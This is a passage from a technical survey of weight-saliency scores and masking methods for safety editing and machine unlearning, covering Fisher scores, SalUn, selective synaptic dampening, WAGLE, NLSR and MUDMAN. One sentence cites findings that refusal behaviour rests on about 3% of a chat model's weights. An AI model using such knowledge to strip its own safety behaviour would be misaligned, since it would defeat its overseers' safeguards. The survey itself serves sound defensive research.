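A safety mask that uses a single threshold for the whole model may succeed because of how many weights it selects in each layer, rather than which ones. Comparing it with a random mask can rule this out if the random mask selects the same number of weights in each layer, but not if it is spread evenly over the model.

### Continual learning

Researchers in continual learning usually test a score by using it in a penalty like the one in elastic weight consolidation. They train one network with this penalty on several tasks in a row, then measure its accuracy on all of them at the end.

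Besides Fisher scores and synaptic intelligence, a third score is common in this field. *Memory Aware Synapses* (2017) measures how much the network's output changes when a weight moves, without using labels or the loss. *Continual Learning in Neural Networks* (2019) presents this as a way for the scores to adapt to whatever data the network meets in use. A safety editor could likewise score weights on a set of prompts without writing reference answers. *Sequential Learning in the Dense Associative Memory* (2024) describes a version that takes the derivative of every output separately. A language model has tens of thousands of outputs, so it is cheaper to use the derivative of their squared length:

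$$\omega_i = \mathbb{E}_x \left| \frac{\partial \lVert q_x \rVert^2}{\partial \theta_i} \right|$$

Here $q_x$ is the list of probabilities the network gives to the possible answers for input $x$, and $\lVert q_x \rVert^2$ is the sum of their squares.

Benzing argued that the memory-aware synapses score is close to the square root of the Fisher score. If the network is confident, one probability dominates the sum, and the derivative is roughly proportional to the absolute slope of that answer's log-probability. If the slopes also follow a bell curve centred near zero, their average absolute value is proportional to the square root of their average squared value. Benzing measured a correlation of about 0.9 between memory-aware synapses and the square root of the Fisher score on one benchmark and almost 1 on another. Synaptic intelligence also correlated closely with the square root of Adam's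 running average of squared gradients, although the correlation weakened on later tasks, where the penalty was strong.

The argument assumes that the model's predictions are confident. In the yes/no model from the section on Fisher information, the formula for memory-aware synapses gives $2p(1-p)\,|2p-1|$. This is zero when the model is undecided ($p = 0.5$), which is where the Fisher score is highest. A small change to the weight would change both probabilities there, but the sum of their squares would barely change. The two scores could therefore rank weights very differently on a forget set that the model has only partly learned.

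All the scores performed about equally well in Benzing's experiments on two benchmarks, permuted MNIST and split CIFAR. Permuted MNIST has ten tasks, each scrambling the pixels of handwritten digits in a different way. Split CIFAR has six tasks with ten kinds of object each. The table gives the average accuracy over all the tasks after training on the last one.

| Score | Permuted MNIST (%) | Split CIFAR (%) |
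| --- | --- | --- |
| Fisher | 97.1 | 73.1 |
| Square root of Fisher | 97.1 | 73.5 |
| Memory-aware synapses | 97.3 | 73.7 |
| Synaptic intelligence | 97.2 | 74.4 |

Synaptic intelligence was less reliable with large batches. With 2,048 images per batch, its accuracy on split CIFAR fell to 70.0%, while a version that used Adam's running average directly, with a correction for batch size, reached 74.4%. This fits Benzing's view that the score depends on gradient noise, because larger batches produce less noisy gradients.

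These results suggest that trying all three scores in a safety edit wouldn't be three independent tests. The results also measure forgetting only indirectly, through accuracy after more training. The Breakout experiment by Kirkpatrick and colleagues came closer to testing whether a low score means a weight is safe to change, and its results were mixed.

There is another reason for caution about using these scores to protect the retain set. Elastic weight consolidation and related methods were designed to preserve old abilities without the old data, and *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* (2021) concluded that none of them had fully solved the problem. Benzing notes that when old data is available, the most effective way to use it appears to be training on it again along with the new data. Safety editors can usually do this because they have a retain set. An edit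 with a Fisher penalty should therefore have to outperform one that uses the same amount of computation for ordinary training on the retain set.

### What the tests support

Pruning researchers tested their scores on a whole task, such as classifying photographs, or on a broad average over language tasks. A safety edit needs a score that works for one behaviour in a model that does many other things, and a good pruning result is little evidence of that. If hazardous biology made up 1% of a test, a model that lost all of it would lose at most 1 percentage point of accuracy, which is less than the typical gap between two pruning methods. A score could therefore rank the weights for hazardous biology completely wrongly and still do well in pruning. The continual-learning tests are somewhat closer, since they measure whether a network keeps one task while it learns another, but the methods tested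 protect the whole old task and don't try to remove part of it.

| Score | What the tests showed it can predict | Data | Was there training after scoring? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Magnitude | Which weights a network can lose | Image classifiers, BERT, large language models | Usually; without it, some large language models fell close to guessing |
| Gradient times weight | Which weights a network can lose, usually less well than magnitude | Image classifiers | Yes |
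| Curvature (Optimal Brain Damage) | The rise in loss from deleting up to about 30% of the weights; which weights a network can lose | One very small network for the loss; image classifiers for accuracy | No for the loss; yes for accuracy |
| Fisher with interactions | Which weights a network can lose if the others compensate | Image classifiers, BERT | Tested both ways on classifiers; yes on BERT |
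| Wanda | Which half of the weights to delete | Large language models, scored on general web text | Tested both ways |
| SparseGPT | Which half of the weights to delete if the others compensate | Large language models, scored on general web text | Tested both ways |
| Movement | Which 3–15% of the weights to keep for one task | BERT | Yes, during pruning |
| Fisher diagonal | Which weights to hold still so that old tasks survive; partly, the damage from random noise | Small image classifiers; a video game | Yes, on new tasks; no for noise |
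| Synaptic intelligence | Which weights to hold still so that old tasks survive | Small image classifiers | Yes, on new tasks |
| Memory-aware synapses | Which weights to hold still so that old tasks survive | Small image classifiers | Yes, on new tasks |

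## Scoring the unwanted behaviour against everything else

Scores from pruning and continual learning measure a weight's importance on one set of examples, but safety editing involves two: a forget set, which shows the unwanted behaviour, and a set that covers the abilities to be kept. Some safety-editing methods score weights only on the forget set and rely on later fine-tuning to protect other abilities. Others score each weight on both sets and compare the scores.

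### Scoring the forget set alone

In SalUn, Fan and colleagues rank weights by the absolute slope of the loss on the forget set alone. They use the retain set only afterwards, in a second loss during fine-tuning. For image classifiers, they fine-tune with a random wrong label for each forget image and the correct labels for the rest.

When a random tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images had to be forgotten, SalUn's masked edit came within 1.15 points of a model retrained without those images, averaged over four measures. Random labelling without a mask was 7.15 points away, although Habbati and colleagues' tests with random masks suggest that such a gain needn't come from the choice of weights. In *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning*, Bai, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared nine earlier methods on the same task, and SalUn came closest to the retrained model, with an average gap of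 1.21 points. Their own method, which keeps the strongest directions in each layer's update instead of individual weights, had a gap of 1.10.

A weight with a large slope on the forget set may also matter for other data. Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, consider the extreme case of zeroing every weight whose Fisher score on the forget set is above zero. Most weights probably meet that condition, so the edit would remove nearly everything the model has learned, including what it learned from the forget set.

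A stricter cut-off leaves fewer shared weights in the mask, but it doesn't single them out for removal. Citalamangalam Kumaran, Parakkal Unni and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning*, expect the damage from unlearning to fall mainly on retained examples that resemble the forgotten ones, so an average over the whole retain set could hide it. They matched each forgotten image with the most similar retained image of the same class and measured accuracy on those 4,575 retained images separately.

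Bai and colleagues give a theoretical reason why masks like SalUn's might help anyway. For each weight, they add the slope of the forgetting objective to the slope of the retain loss. If both slopes are large but their sum is small, they must have opposite signs, so a small step that improves one objective worsens the other. Freezing the weights where the sum is small avoids some of these conflicts.

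This argument doesn't quite fit SalUn, whose mask uses the forget slope alone. If a weight's two slopes are −1.0 and +0.9, the combined slope is −0.1, which by this argument is a reason to freeze the weight. SalUn would probably select it because its forget slope is large. The slopes can also conflict when the combined slope is large. For example, −1.0 and +0.3 have opposite signs but add up to −0.7.

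### Ratio, difference and exclusion

A contrastive score compares a weight's importance on the forget set with its importance on the retain set. The editor can divide the forget score by the retain score, subtract the retain score from the forget score, or exclude weights that rank high on both sets.

The table shows the first two methods applied to the four weights from earlier sections, now with a separate Fisher score for each set. The increase in loss from deleting weight $i$ is estimated as $\tfrac{1}{2}F_i\theta_i^2$, which leaves out the slope term.

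| Weight | Value | Forget Fisher | Retain Fisher | Ratio | Forget deletion cost | Retain deletion cost | Difference in cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2.0 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 2.0 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.1 | 8 | 10 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| C | 0.5 | 3 | 1 | 3.0 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| D | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 8.3 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.22 |

A mask based on forget Fisher alone would select B first, although B matters even more to the retain set. The ratio ranks D first and the difference in deletion cost ranks C first, but both rank B last.

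The ratio and the difference disagree about C and D partly because they treat the size of the weight differently. In a ratio of deletion costs, the weight cancels:

$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}F_{f,i}\,\theta_i^2}{\tfrac{1}{2}F_{r,i}\,\theta_i^2} = \frac{F_{f,i}}{F_{r,i}}$$

In a difference, it remains:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}F_{f,i}\,\theta_i^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}F_{r,i}\,\theta_i^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\theta_i^2\,(F_{f,i} - F_{r,i})$$

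The same cancellation turns a ratio of gradient-times-weight scores into a ratio of slopes. An editor who uses a ratio therefore gets the same ranking from a score for deletion as from a score for small adjustments. The choice of score can change the ranking if the editor uses a difference instead. If C's value were 0.4 instead of 0.5, its difference in deletion scores would fall to 0.16, below D's, but C would still have the largest difference in Fisher scores.

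A ratio suits an editor who can accept a fixed amount of damage to the retain set, because it ranks weights by how much forgetting they give per unit of damage. A difference suits an editor who can change a fixed number of weights and cares equally about the two losses. Suppose the editor can delete only one weight. Deleting C raises the forget loss by 0.375 and the retain loss by 0.125, while deleting D raises them by 0.25 and 0.03. The difference favours C if the two losses count equally, but it favours D if the editor counts retain damage more than about 1.3 times as heavily as forgetting.

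Exclusion uses only the rankings. The editor selects the top-scoring weights on the forget set and excludes any that also score near the top on the retain set. The result depends heavily on the two cut-offs. In the table, B and C have the highest Fisher scores on both sets, so selecting the top half on the forget set and excluding the top half on the retain set leaves no weights to edit. Excluding only the top quarter on the retain set leaves C. Selecting the top three on the forget set and excluding the top half on the retain set leaves D.

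Exclusion can also rule out weights that need editing. Foster and colleagues expect a large overlap between the weights that matter to the two sets. If most of the unwanted behaviour depends on shared weights, excluding them leaves too few weights to edit.

### Selective synaptic dampening

Foster and colleagues use the ratio twice, first to select weights and then to decide how far to shrink them. Selective synaptic dampening (SSD) works as follows:

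1. Compute each weight's Fisher score on the forget set, $F_{f,i}$, and on the retain set, $F_{r,i}$.
2. Select the weight if $F_{f,i} > \alpha F_{r,i}$, where α sets how specific to the forget set a weight must be.
3. Multiply each selected weight by

$$\beta_i = \min\left(1,\ \lambda\,\frac{F_{r,i}}{F_{f,i}}\right)$$

Here λ controls how strongly the edit shrinks weights and is unrelated to the λ in the fine-tuning loss. The minimum ensures that no weight grows. There is no further training.

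With α = 2.5 and λ = 1, the method selects C and D from the table. It multiplies C by 1/3, which takes it from 0.5 to 0.17, and D by 0.12, which takes it from 1.0 to 0.12. D shrinks more because it is more specific to the forget set.

Foster and colleagues introduced gradual shrinking because zeroing treats a weight just over the threshold like one far above it. At their settings, though, the edit comes close to zeroing. Every selected weight has $F_{r,i}/F_{f,i}$ below $1/\alpha$, so its multiplier is below $\lambda/\alpha$. For ResNet18, one of their image classifiers, they used α = 10 and λ = 1 on the CIFAR datasets, which shrinks every selected weight by more than 90%. For face recognition they used α = 50 and λ = 0.1, which shrinks them by more than 99.8%.

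In practice they replace the retain Fisher score with one computed on the full training set, $F_{D,i}$. They can compute it once, discard the data and reuse the score for later requests. The two scores are nearly the same when the forget set is small, but the substitution matters for larger forget sets. If the forget set makes up a share $p$ of the training data, then

$$F_{D,i} = p\,F_{f,i} + (1-p)\,F_{r,i}$$

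so $F_{f,i}/F_{D,i}$ can never exceed $1/p$. With α = 10, a forget set of 1% selects weights whose forget score is more than 11 times their retain score. A forget set of 5% raises that requirement to 19 times, and at 10% no weight can qualify. An editor who wants to forget more data therefore has to lower α or compute the retain score separately.

In 2023, Foster and colleagues removed the rocket class from a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-100. Accuracy on rockets fell from 80.9% to 0, while accuracy on the other classes fell only from 76.3% to 74.5%. A retrained model scored 72.8% on the other classes. The edit changed 1.7% of the weights and took about 2 minutes, compared with 30 for retraining. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) found in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* that refusal behaviour also depends on a small share of weights, about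 3% in the chat models they studied.

The method could also forget too much. In one test, a classifier sorted pictures into 20 broad categories after forgetting pictures of the sea. A ResNet18 retrained without the sea pictures still put 91% of them in the right category, presumably because it had learned from similar pictures, but the dampened one put only 75% in the right category.

Later comparisons have been less favourable to SSD. On hazardous biology, it lost more general knowledge than hazardous knowledge, as the first section described. Bai and colleagues found that it forgot too little when the forget set was a random tenth of CIFAR-10. The model uses much the same weights for a random set of images as for the remaining ones, so the two Fisher scores should be close for most weights and few would pass a high threshold. Foster and colleagues had themselves identified this overlap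 as a problem for future work.

### Weights that matter to neither set

A ratio can rank a weight highly because its retain score is tiny, even if its forget score is tiny too. A fifth weight with a value of 1.0, a forget Fisher score of 0.0002 and a retain Fisher score of 0.00001 would have a ratio of 20, higher than any in the table, but deleting it would raise the forget loss by only 0.0001. A mask full of such weights would remove little of the unwanted behaviour, though it would also do little harm.

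The usual remedy is to add a constant to the denominator. Adding 0.01 to every retain score lowers the fifth weight's ratio to 0.02 but leaves D's at 7.1. The constant has to be large enough to matter. Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues added $10^{-8}$, mainly to avoid dividing by zero. In *GRIN*, Anjarlekar and Pombra (2026), in *LLM Unlearning using Gradient Ratio-Based Influence Estimation and Noise Injection*, used

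$$s_i = \frac{|g_{f,i}|}{|g_{r,i}| + \epsilon}$$

with ε set to the 5th percentile of the absolute retain slopes, so the constant adapts to the model.

Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues compared ratio and difference directly. They trained a ResNet18 on 40,000 CIFAR-10 images and then tried to remove the influence of 5,000 of them, chosen at random. For each weight, they computed gradient-times-weight scores on the images to be removed and on the retain set, then combined the two scores as a ratio or a difference, setting negative differences to zero. They selected whole neurons containing up to 30% of the model's weights, reset those weights to random values and retrained them on the retain set. The table shows the versions that computed retain scores from a sample of 5,000 images.

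| Score | Accuracy on new images (%) | Accuracy on forgotten images (%) | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model retrained from scratch | 85.9 | 86.3 | 0.4 |
| Forget set only | 83.3 | 83.6 | 0.3 |
| Difference | 85.3 | 85.8 | 0.5 |
| Ratio | 87.1 | 90.2 | 3.1 |

The forgotten images are a random sample, so a model that has forgotten them should do about as well on them as on new images. The forget-only score and the difference both pass this test, but the difference keeps 2 points more accuracy. The ratio leaves a gap of 3.1 points between forgotten and new images, so the model has not forgotten all of them. The researchers suggest that the ratio favoured neurons with low retain scores even when they mattered little to the forget set. Resetting a weight can also move it a long way, so its size affects the result, and the ratio discards that information.

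Accuracy on the lookalike images also fell less with the difference than with the forget-only score. It was 0.04 points below the retrained model's with the difference (about 2 images) and 0.31 points below with the forget-only score (about 14 images).

They also tried multiplying the forget score by 3, 5 or 7 before subtracting. Accuracy on new images fell steadily from 84.4% to 83.5%, approaching the forget-only result, as expected when the retain score counts for less. But they report only one result for each setting, and using all 35,000 retain images instead of the sample lowered the difference score's accuracy on new images by half a point. The smaller gaps between methods may therefore be noise.

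Anjarlekar and Pombra found that a ratio could work better on a language model. They fine-tuned the selected weights to make the model refuse questions about TOFU's invented authors. They measured the model's remaining knowledge by checking whether its answers contained the key facts.

| Score for the mask | Key facts, forget set | Key facts, retain set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forget slope only | 0.034 | 0.885 |
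| WAGLE | 0.036 | 0.913 |
| Ratio of slopes | 0.016 | 0.933 |

The ratio did best on both sets, but it had no such advantage on hazardous computer-security knowledge in Zephyr-7B. It gave 28.0% on the hazard test and 57.0% on general knowledge, compared with 27.4% and 56.5% for the forget slope alone, and 28.2% and 57.1% for training all the weights. Adding random noise to the ratio's selected weights before training improved the result to 26.0% and 57.7%, but noise also helped when training every weight, so this gain isn't evidence that the ratio is a good way to choose weights.

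The two experiments differ in the edit as well as the model. Resetting weights makes large changes, which favours a score that includes the weight's size, whereas fine-tuning makes small changes. In one step of gradient ascent, updating weight $i$ raises the forget loss by $\eta g_{f,i}^2$ and changes the retain loss by $\eta g_{f,i}g_{r,i}$, so the amount of forgetting per unit of retain change is $|g_{f,i}|/|g_{r,i}|$. Anjarlekar and Pombra use this ratio, apart from their constant. Because the ratio uses absolute values, it doesn't distinguish a rise in the retain loss from a fall, which would be desirable.

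### WAGLE's two terms

Jia and colleagues derived WAGLE's score by asking how the forget loss would change if an editor rescaled one weight and the model then readjusted to keep its retain loss as low as possible. As in SNIP, they multiply each weight by a switch $c_i$, which starts at 1. Let $\theta_i^*$ be the value of the weight that minimises the retain loss for a given switch setting. The model then uses $c_i\theta_i^*$ in its calculations. Treating each weight separately, the product and chain rules give

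$$\left.\frac{dL_{\text{forget}}}{dc_i}\right|_{c_i=1} = g_{f,i}\left(\theta_i + \frac{d\theta_i^*}{dc_i}\right)$$

where $L_{\text{forget}}$ is the loss on the forget set. The derivative $d\theta_i^*/dc_i$ describes the readjustment. Calculating it exactly requires the Hessian of the retain loss, so Jia and colleagues assume that every weight has the same curvature γ and that weights don't interact. They approximate the derivative as $-g_{r,i}/\gamma$, which gives

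$$S_i = \theta_i\, g_{f,i} - \frac{1}{\gamma}\, g_{r,i}\, g_{f,i}$$

They rank weights by the absolute value of $S_i$. The term $\theta_i g_{f,i}$ is the signed version of SNIP's pruning score, computed on the forget set. The other term uses the retain set.

The value of γ determines which term dominates. For hazardous knowledge and TOFU, Jia and colleagues set γ to $10^{-6}$, which multiplies the product of the two slopes by a million. As a rough illustration, if the retain gradient of a model with seven billion weights has a total length of 1, a typical slope is about $1.2 \times 10^{-5}$. For a weight of 0.02, the pruning term is then $0.02\,g_{f,i}$ and the product term is $12\,g_{f,i}$, or 600 times as large, so the ranking is almost the same as ranking by $|g_{f,i}\,g_{r,i}|$.

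For removing Harry Potter text and toxic language, they set γ to $10^4$ and $10^6$. The product term then nearly vanishes instead, and WAGLE becomes a SNIP score on the forget set alone. They reasoned that γ should be small when the retain set resembles the training data and large when it doesn't, but in effect the setting switches between two different scores.

At the setting for hazardous knowledge, WAGLE ranks weights higher if they matter to both the forget set and the retain set. For example, if weight P has slopes of 0.1 on the forget set and 0.001 on the retain set, and weight Q has a slope of 0.05 on both, the product of the slopes is 0.0001 for P and 0.0025 for Q, so WAGLE ranks Q higher. Ranking by the ratio of the slopes would put P first, since the ratio is 100 for P and 1 for Q. Q is also the kind of weight that should be frozen according to Bai and colleagues' argument, because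 gradient ascent on the forget set and ordinary training on the retain set push it in opposite directions with equal force.

The sign of the product is useful, but ranking by absolute value discards it. A gradient-ascent step on the forget set changes the retain loss in proportion to $g_{f,i}\,g_{r,i}$, so a positive product predicts damage and a negative one predicts improvement.

A contrast between the sets therefore doesn't explain WAGLE's good results on hazardous biology. Its masks select 80% to 95% of the weights, so the score mainly determines which weights to freeze. At this setting, WAGLE freezes weights with a slope near zero on at least one set. Some of those weights may matter only for the forget set, and a contrastive score would rank them first for editing.

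The derivation also has a gap. If the switch halves a weight, the model can restore its old behaviour by doubling the weight. Differentiating the condition for a minimum, with curvature γ, gives

$$\frac{d\theta_i^*}{dc_i} = -\frac{g_{r,i}}{\gamma} - \theta_i$$

The formula in WAGLE omits the final $-\theta_i$, which would cancel the pruning term exactly. The product term would also be zero, because the slope $g_{r,i}$ is zero at a true minimum of the retain loss. The full calculation therefore gives zero for every weight, because a model that can readjust freely can undo any small rescaling. WAGLE's score may still be useful in practice, but its derivation doesn't explain why.

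### When the two gradients mirror each other

Another problem with scores built from average slopes is that the retain set adds no information to them if the forget and retain sets together make up the training data and the model is at a minimum of the total training loss. As described earlier, the weighted slopes of the two sets then cancel. If $p$ is again the forget set's share of the data, every weight has the same ratio of absolute slopes, $(1-p)/p$, so the ratio can't rank the weights. Adding a constant to the denominator, as *GRIN* does, gives the same ranking as SalUn. So does WAGLE's product, which is now proportional to $g_{f,i}^2$, and so does a difference of absolute slopes if the forget set is less than half of the data.

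TOFU comes close to this situation, since researchers fine-tune the model on exactly the forget and retain sets before unlearning. Training stops short of an exact minimum, and researchers often estimate the slopes from samples, so the rankings don't match perfectly. The ratio and the forget slope gave different results in Anjarlekar and Pombra's TOFU experiment. But the closer the model is to a minimum, the more any difference between the rankings reflects incomplete training and sampling noise. The problem is less likely when unlearning hazardous biology, where the retain set is usually Wikipedia text rather than the rest of the training data.

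Fisher scores avoid the problem if the program squares each example's gradient before averaging. PerTA and MMUNLEARNER square the average gradient instead, so at an exact minimum their ratios would also be the same for every weight.

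## Deciding how many weights to change and what to do to them

A saliency score ranks the weights, but the editor still has to decide how many to change and what to do to them. These decisions affect each other because setting a weight to zero usually changes it much more than fine-tuning does, so an edit that zeroes weights can work by changing far fewer of them.

### Kinds of edit

The edits described so far set the selected weights to zero, shrink them or fine-tune them. An editor can also restore them by copying their values from a safer version of the model.

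Another option is to reset weights to random values and then retrain them. *Machine unlearning through fine-grained model parameters perturbation* (2024) describes two methods that differ only in whether they reset weights. EU-K resets a network's last K layers and retrains them on the retain set. CF-K trains the same layers on the same data without resetting them, so it removes the unwanted material only if further training overwrites it. Reload, the method in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026), combines gradient ascent, a reset, and fine-tuning to repair the model. On language models, it edits only one layer, chosen by trial.

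Each edit changes a weight by a different amount. Putting that amount into the expansion used for pruning shows which scores predict the edit's effect.

| Edit | Change to weight $i$ | Scores that predict the effect | Mismatches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zeroing | $-\theta_i$ | Signed gradient times weight; curvature score; Wanda, for the layer's output | Slope or Fisher score alone, which predict the effect of a small step |
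| Shrinking to a fraction $\beta$ | $-(1-\beta)\theta_i$ | The same scores, with the slope term multiplied by $1-\beta$ and the curvature term by its square | Selective synaptic dampening's Fisher ratio, which omits the weight's size |
| Resetting to a random value $r$ | $r-\theta_i$ | Deletion cost plus a term for the spread of $r$ | Gradient times weight, which ignores $r$ |
| Masked fine-tuning | A small step along the slope | Slope on the forget set; Fisher score for damage to the retain set | Magnitude, Wanda and SNIP, which predict deletion |
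| Restoring | Safer value minus $\theta_i$ | Slope times the distance to the safer value | Wanda and SNIP, which ignore the safer value |

WAGLE also has a mismatch, because Jia and colleagues select weights with a score based on rescaling but then fine-tune them. Such mismatches matter less when the editor ranks weights by a ratio of forget and retain scores, because the weight's size cancels out.

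Resetting weights to random values can reverse a ranking based on deletion. If the random values have mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, resetting a weight raises the loss by $\tfrac{1}{2}h_{ii}\sigma^2$ more than deleting it, on average. In the earlier four-weight example, deleting weight C raised the loss by 0.125 and deleting weight B raised it by 0.05. With a standard deviation of 0.2, resetting C raises the loss by 0.145 on average, and resetting B raises it by 0.25. The order reverses because B's second derivative is ten times as large as C's.

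Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, used a score that matches their edit, which was to set weights to zero. They ranked weights by the signed product of weight and slope on 412 harmful responses. A negative product predicts that zeroing the weight will make those responses less likely, so they zeroed only weights with strongly negative products. They excluded weights with a high absolute product on ordinary instructions. This gave a better trade-off than the other combinations of signed and absolute scores they tried.

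On Llama-3.1-8B, the edit reduced the harmfulness of answers under one automated attack from 0.281 to 0.002, on a scale from 0 to 1. The scores worked much better when the scoring text left out the markup that separates turns in a chat, perhaps because the markup raised the scores of weights that process the format.

### Restoring weights from a safer model

Yi and colleagues designed NLSR for companies that let customers fine-tune a model on their own data. In the main test, 5% of the 1,000 fine-tuning examples were harmful, and after fine-tuning, Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to 56.6% of harmful questions. Fine-tuning changed only an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the frozen model, so NLSR edits only the adapter.

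The method first builds a reference that is safer than the original model. Yi and colleagues trained one adapter on harmless answers ($W_0$) and trained it further on pairs of better and worse answers ($W_a$). They then extended the change between the two:

$$W_e = W_a + \beta\,(W_a - W_0)$$

They set β = 0.9, so a weight that moved from 0.4 to 0.5 would become 0.59 in the reference. To find the weights that matter for safety, they simplify each layer while preserving its outputs on safety data, then take the largest 20% of the simplified weights. Finally, they compare these weights in the reference and the customer's model, and copy the reference values into randomly chosen layers. Layers that differ more are more likely to be chosen.

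They also tried choosing the weights in other ways:

| Weights restored | Unsafe answers (%) |
| --- | --- |
| None | 56.6 |
| Random | 46.1 |
| Wanda | 31.4 |
| SNIP | 30.1 |
| NLSR's own score | 20.4 |

Accuracy on the customer's task didn't fall in any version. The gap between random and scored weights suggests that the choice of weights matters for this edit. The choice of reference also matters. On a news-classification task, 44.4% of answers were unsafe after restoring from a reference without the extension, and 29.9% after restoring from one with it. Restoring fewer weights left the model less safe but improved its accuracy on the customer's task.

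None of these scores includes how far each weight has to move. A weight may be vital to safety but need no repair because the customer's training did not change it. NLSR uses this distance only for whole layers.

Later methods restore safety without copying selected weights. *You Snooze, You Lose* (2026) trains a second network to translate a customer's adapter into a safe one. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) moves the model back in several steps. After three steps, the model's losses correlated with the original model's at 0.996 on harmful examples but only 0.460 on ordinary instructions.

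### Masks that change during training

SalUn keeps one mask for the whole run, although the slopes change as the model does. Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, choose the weights again at every step. Let $g_u$ be the gradient of the unlearning loss, which the edit tries to lower, and $g_r$ the gradient of the retain loss. Their rule, Disruption Masking, is

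$$m_i = 1 \ \text{ if } \ \operatorname{sign}(g_{u,i}) = \operatorname{sign}(g_{r,i}), \quad \text{otherwise } 0$$

When the signs agree, a small step that helps unlearning also lowers the retain loss. The following example has four weights.

| Weight | Unlearning slope | Retain slope | May it change? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | Yes |
| 2 | −0.4 | 0.1 | No |
| 3 | 0.3 | −0.3 | No |
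| 4 | 0.1 | 0.05 | Yes |

With a step size of 0.1 and no mask, the unlearning loss falls by 0.051 and the retain loss rises by 0.0025. With the mask, the unlearning loss falls by only 0.026, but the retain loss also falls, by 0.0105. The rule uses the sign that WAGLE discards when it takes absolute values.

Sondej and colleagues tested several alternatives to the sign rule on a language model with 14 million weights that they were training to forget how to write Python. Adding up absolute retain slopes, which resembles a Fisher penalty, worked worse. They also tried selecting the weights that would help unlearning most and harm performance on the retain set least. This worked best when they selected about 50% of the weights, roughly the share that the sign rule selects, so they kept the simpler rule.

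The complete method, MUDMAN, also keeps the size of the unlearning gradient constant and computes that gradient on a copy of the model that is relearning the forget set. In tests that retrained each edited model on the unwanted material, MUDMAN beat an adapted version of TAR, an earlier method, by 40%, and most of that improvement came from the mask.

The guarantee applies only to small steps and accurate slopes. *Improving Unlearning with Model Updates Probably Aligned with Gradients* (Dine, Furon and Faure, 2025) derives the same sign rule and calculates how often noise in a batch of examples could make it wrong. If both measured slopes are one standard error above zero, the chance that their true signs agree is 73%. In the paper's image classifiers, the signs probably agreed for about a quarter of the weights and probably disagreed for another quarter. For the remaining half, the batch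 gave almost no information about whether the signs agreed.

MUDMAN reduces this noise by averaging retain slopes over recent batches. Averaging the unlearning slopes too did not help. Sondej and colleagues concluded that an editor needs to know accurately which weights would harm the retain set, but needs only a rougher idea of which weights affect the forget set. This is a reason to use more computation for retain scores than for forget scores.

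They also tried computing the unlearning gradient once, on the original model, while continuing to update the retain gradient. This worked about as well as the full method at first, but the stored gradient later became outdated. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) instead learns the mask gradually over many training batches, so that one unusual batch has less effect. To save computation, Bai and colleagues recompute their filter only for attention layers and use fixed masks elsewhere.

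A mask that is renewed at each step doesn't confine the edit to a small part of the model. If it selected a random half of the weights each time, 99.9% of them would have changed at least once after ten steps. So although such a mask can protect performance on the retain set, it can't be used to find where the model stored the behaviour.

### How many weights to change

Published edits change very different shares of a model's weights. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) fine-tunes 7 million of the roughly 7 billion weights in Llama-2-7B, while SalUn usually selects half of a network's weights. *Unlearning for One-Step Generative Models via Unbalanced Optimal Transport* (2026) tested image models that generate a picture in a single pass. Updating half the weights ruined the pictures, so the researchers reduced the share to 5%.

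| Edit | Share of weights changed |
| --- | --- |
| Zeroing (Orgad and colleagues) | 0.0005–0.001% |
| Fine-tuning parts of selected layers (*Forgetting Only What Matters*) | 0.1% |
| Zeroing (Si and colleagues) | About 3% |
| SalUn on one-step image models | 5% |
| Restoring (Yi and colleagues) | 20% of the adapter in the restored layers |
| MUDMAN | About 50% of the trained weights at each step |
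| SalUn, usual setting | 50% |
| WAGLE | 80–95% |

Changing fewer weights doesn't always do less damage, because each one may have to move further. Suppose an editor wants to raise the forget loss by 0.1, and two weights each have a slope of 1 on the forget set. On the retain set, their slopes are zero and their second derivatives are 1. Moving both weights by 0.05 raises the retain loss by 0.0025, while moving only one by 0.1 raises it by 0.005, twice as much.

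The result reverses if the second weight has a second derivative of 99 on the retain set. Moving both by 0.05 then raises the retain loss by 0.125, while freezing the second weight limits the rise to 0.005. The best choice is to move the first by 0.099 and the second by 0.001, which raises it by 0.00495. In general, if weights don't interact, the smallest possible damage for a rise of $R$ in the forget loss is

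$$\frac{R^2}{2\sum_i g_{f,i}^2 / h_{r,i}}$$

where the sum covers the weights that may change and $h_{r,i}$ is the second derivative on the retain set. Freezing a weight removes a term from the sum, so with ideal step sizes a mask can only increase the damage. A mask helps ordinary fine-tuning because the step sizes aren't ideal, and freezing a sensitive weight is a rough way of giving it a smaller step. The formula also suggests ranking weights by $g_{f,i}^2/h_{r,i}$, with a Fisher score as an estimate of $h_{r,i}$.

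Jia and colleagues chose weights with Wanda and used unlearning to make a model forget TOFU's fictional authors. As they selected a smaller share of the weights, forgetting dropped sharply and general ability improved. Part of that improvement probably came from forgetting less, so a fair comparison would adjust the training until the model forgot the same amount at every share.

Researchers choose the share of weights to change by trial and error. Orgad and colleagues tried several cut-offs for the harmful and ordinary scores. Among the edits that brought harmfulness below 0.1 on validation prompts, they kept the one with the best accuracy on general-knowledge questions. Their share came to only 40,000 to 80,000 weights in Llama-3.1-8B, and deleting the next-ranked weights instead didn't reproduce the effect.

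### Ranking within layers or across the model

SalUn ranks all the weights in the model together, as Habbati and colleagues state when defining its mask. *GRAIL* (2025) selects the top few percent of weights in each layer, then freezes those that matter for both the forget and retain data. *SIMU* also sets a separate threshold for each layer.

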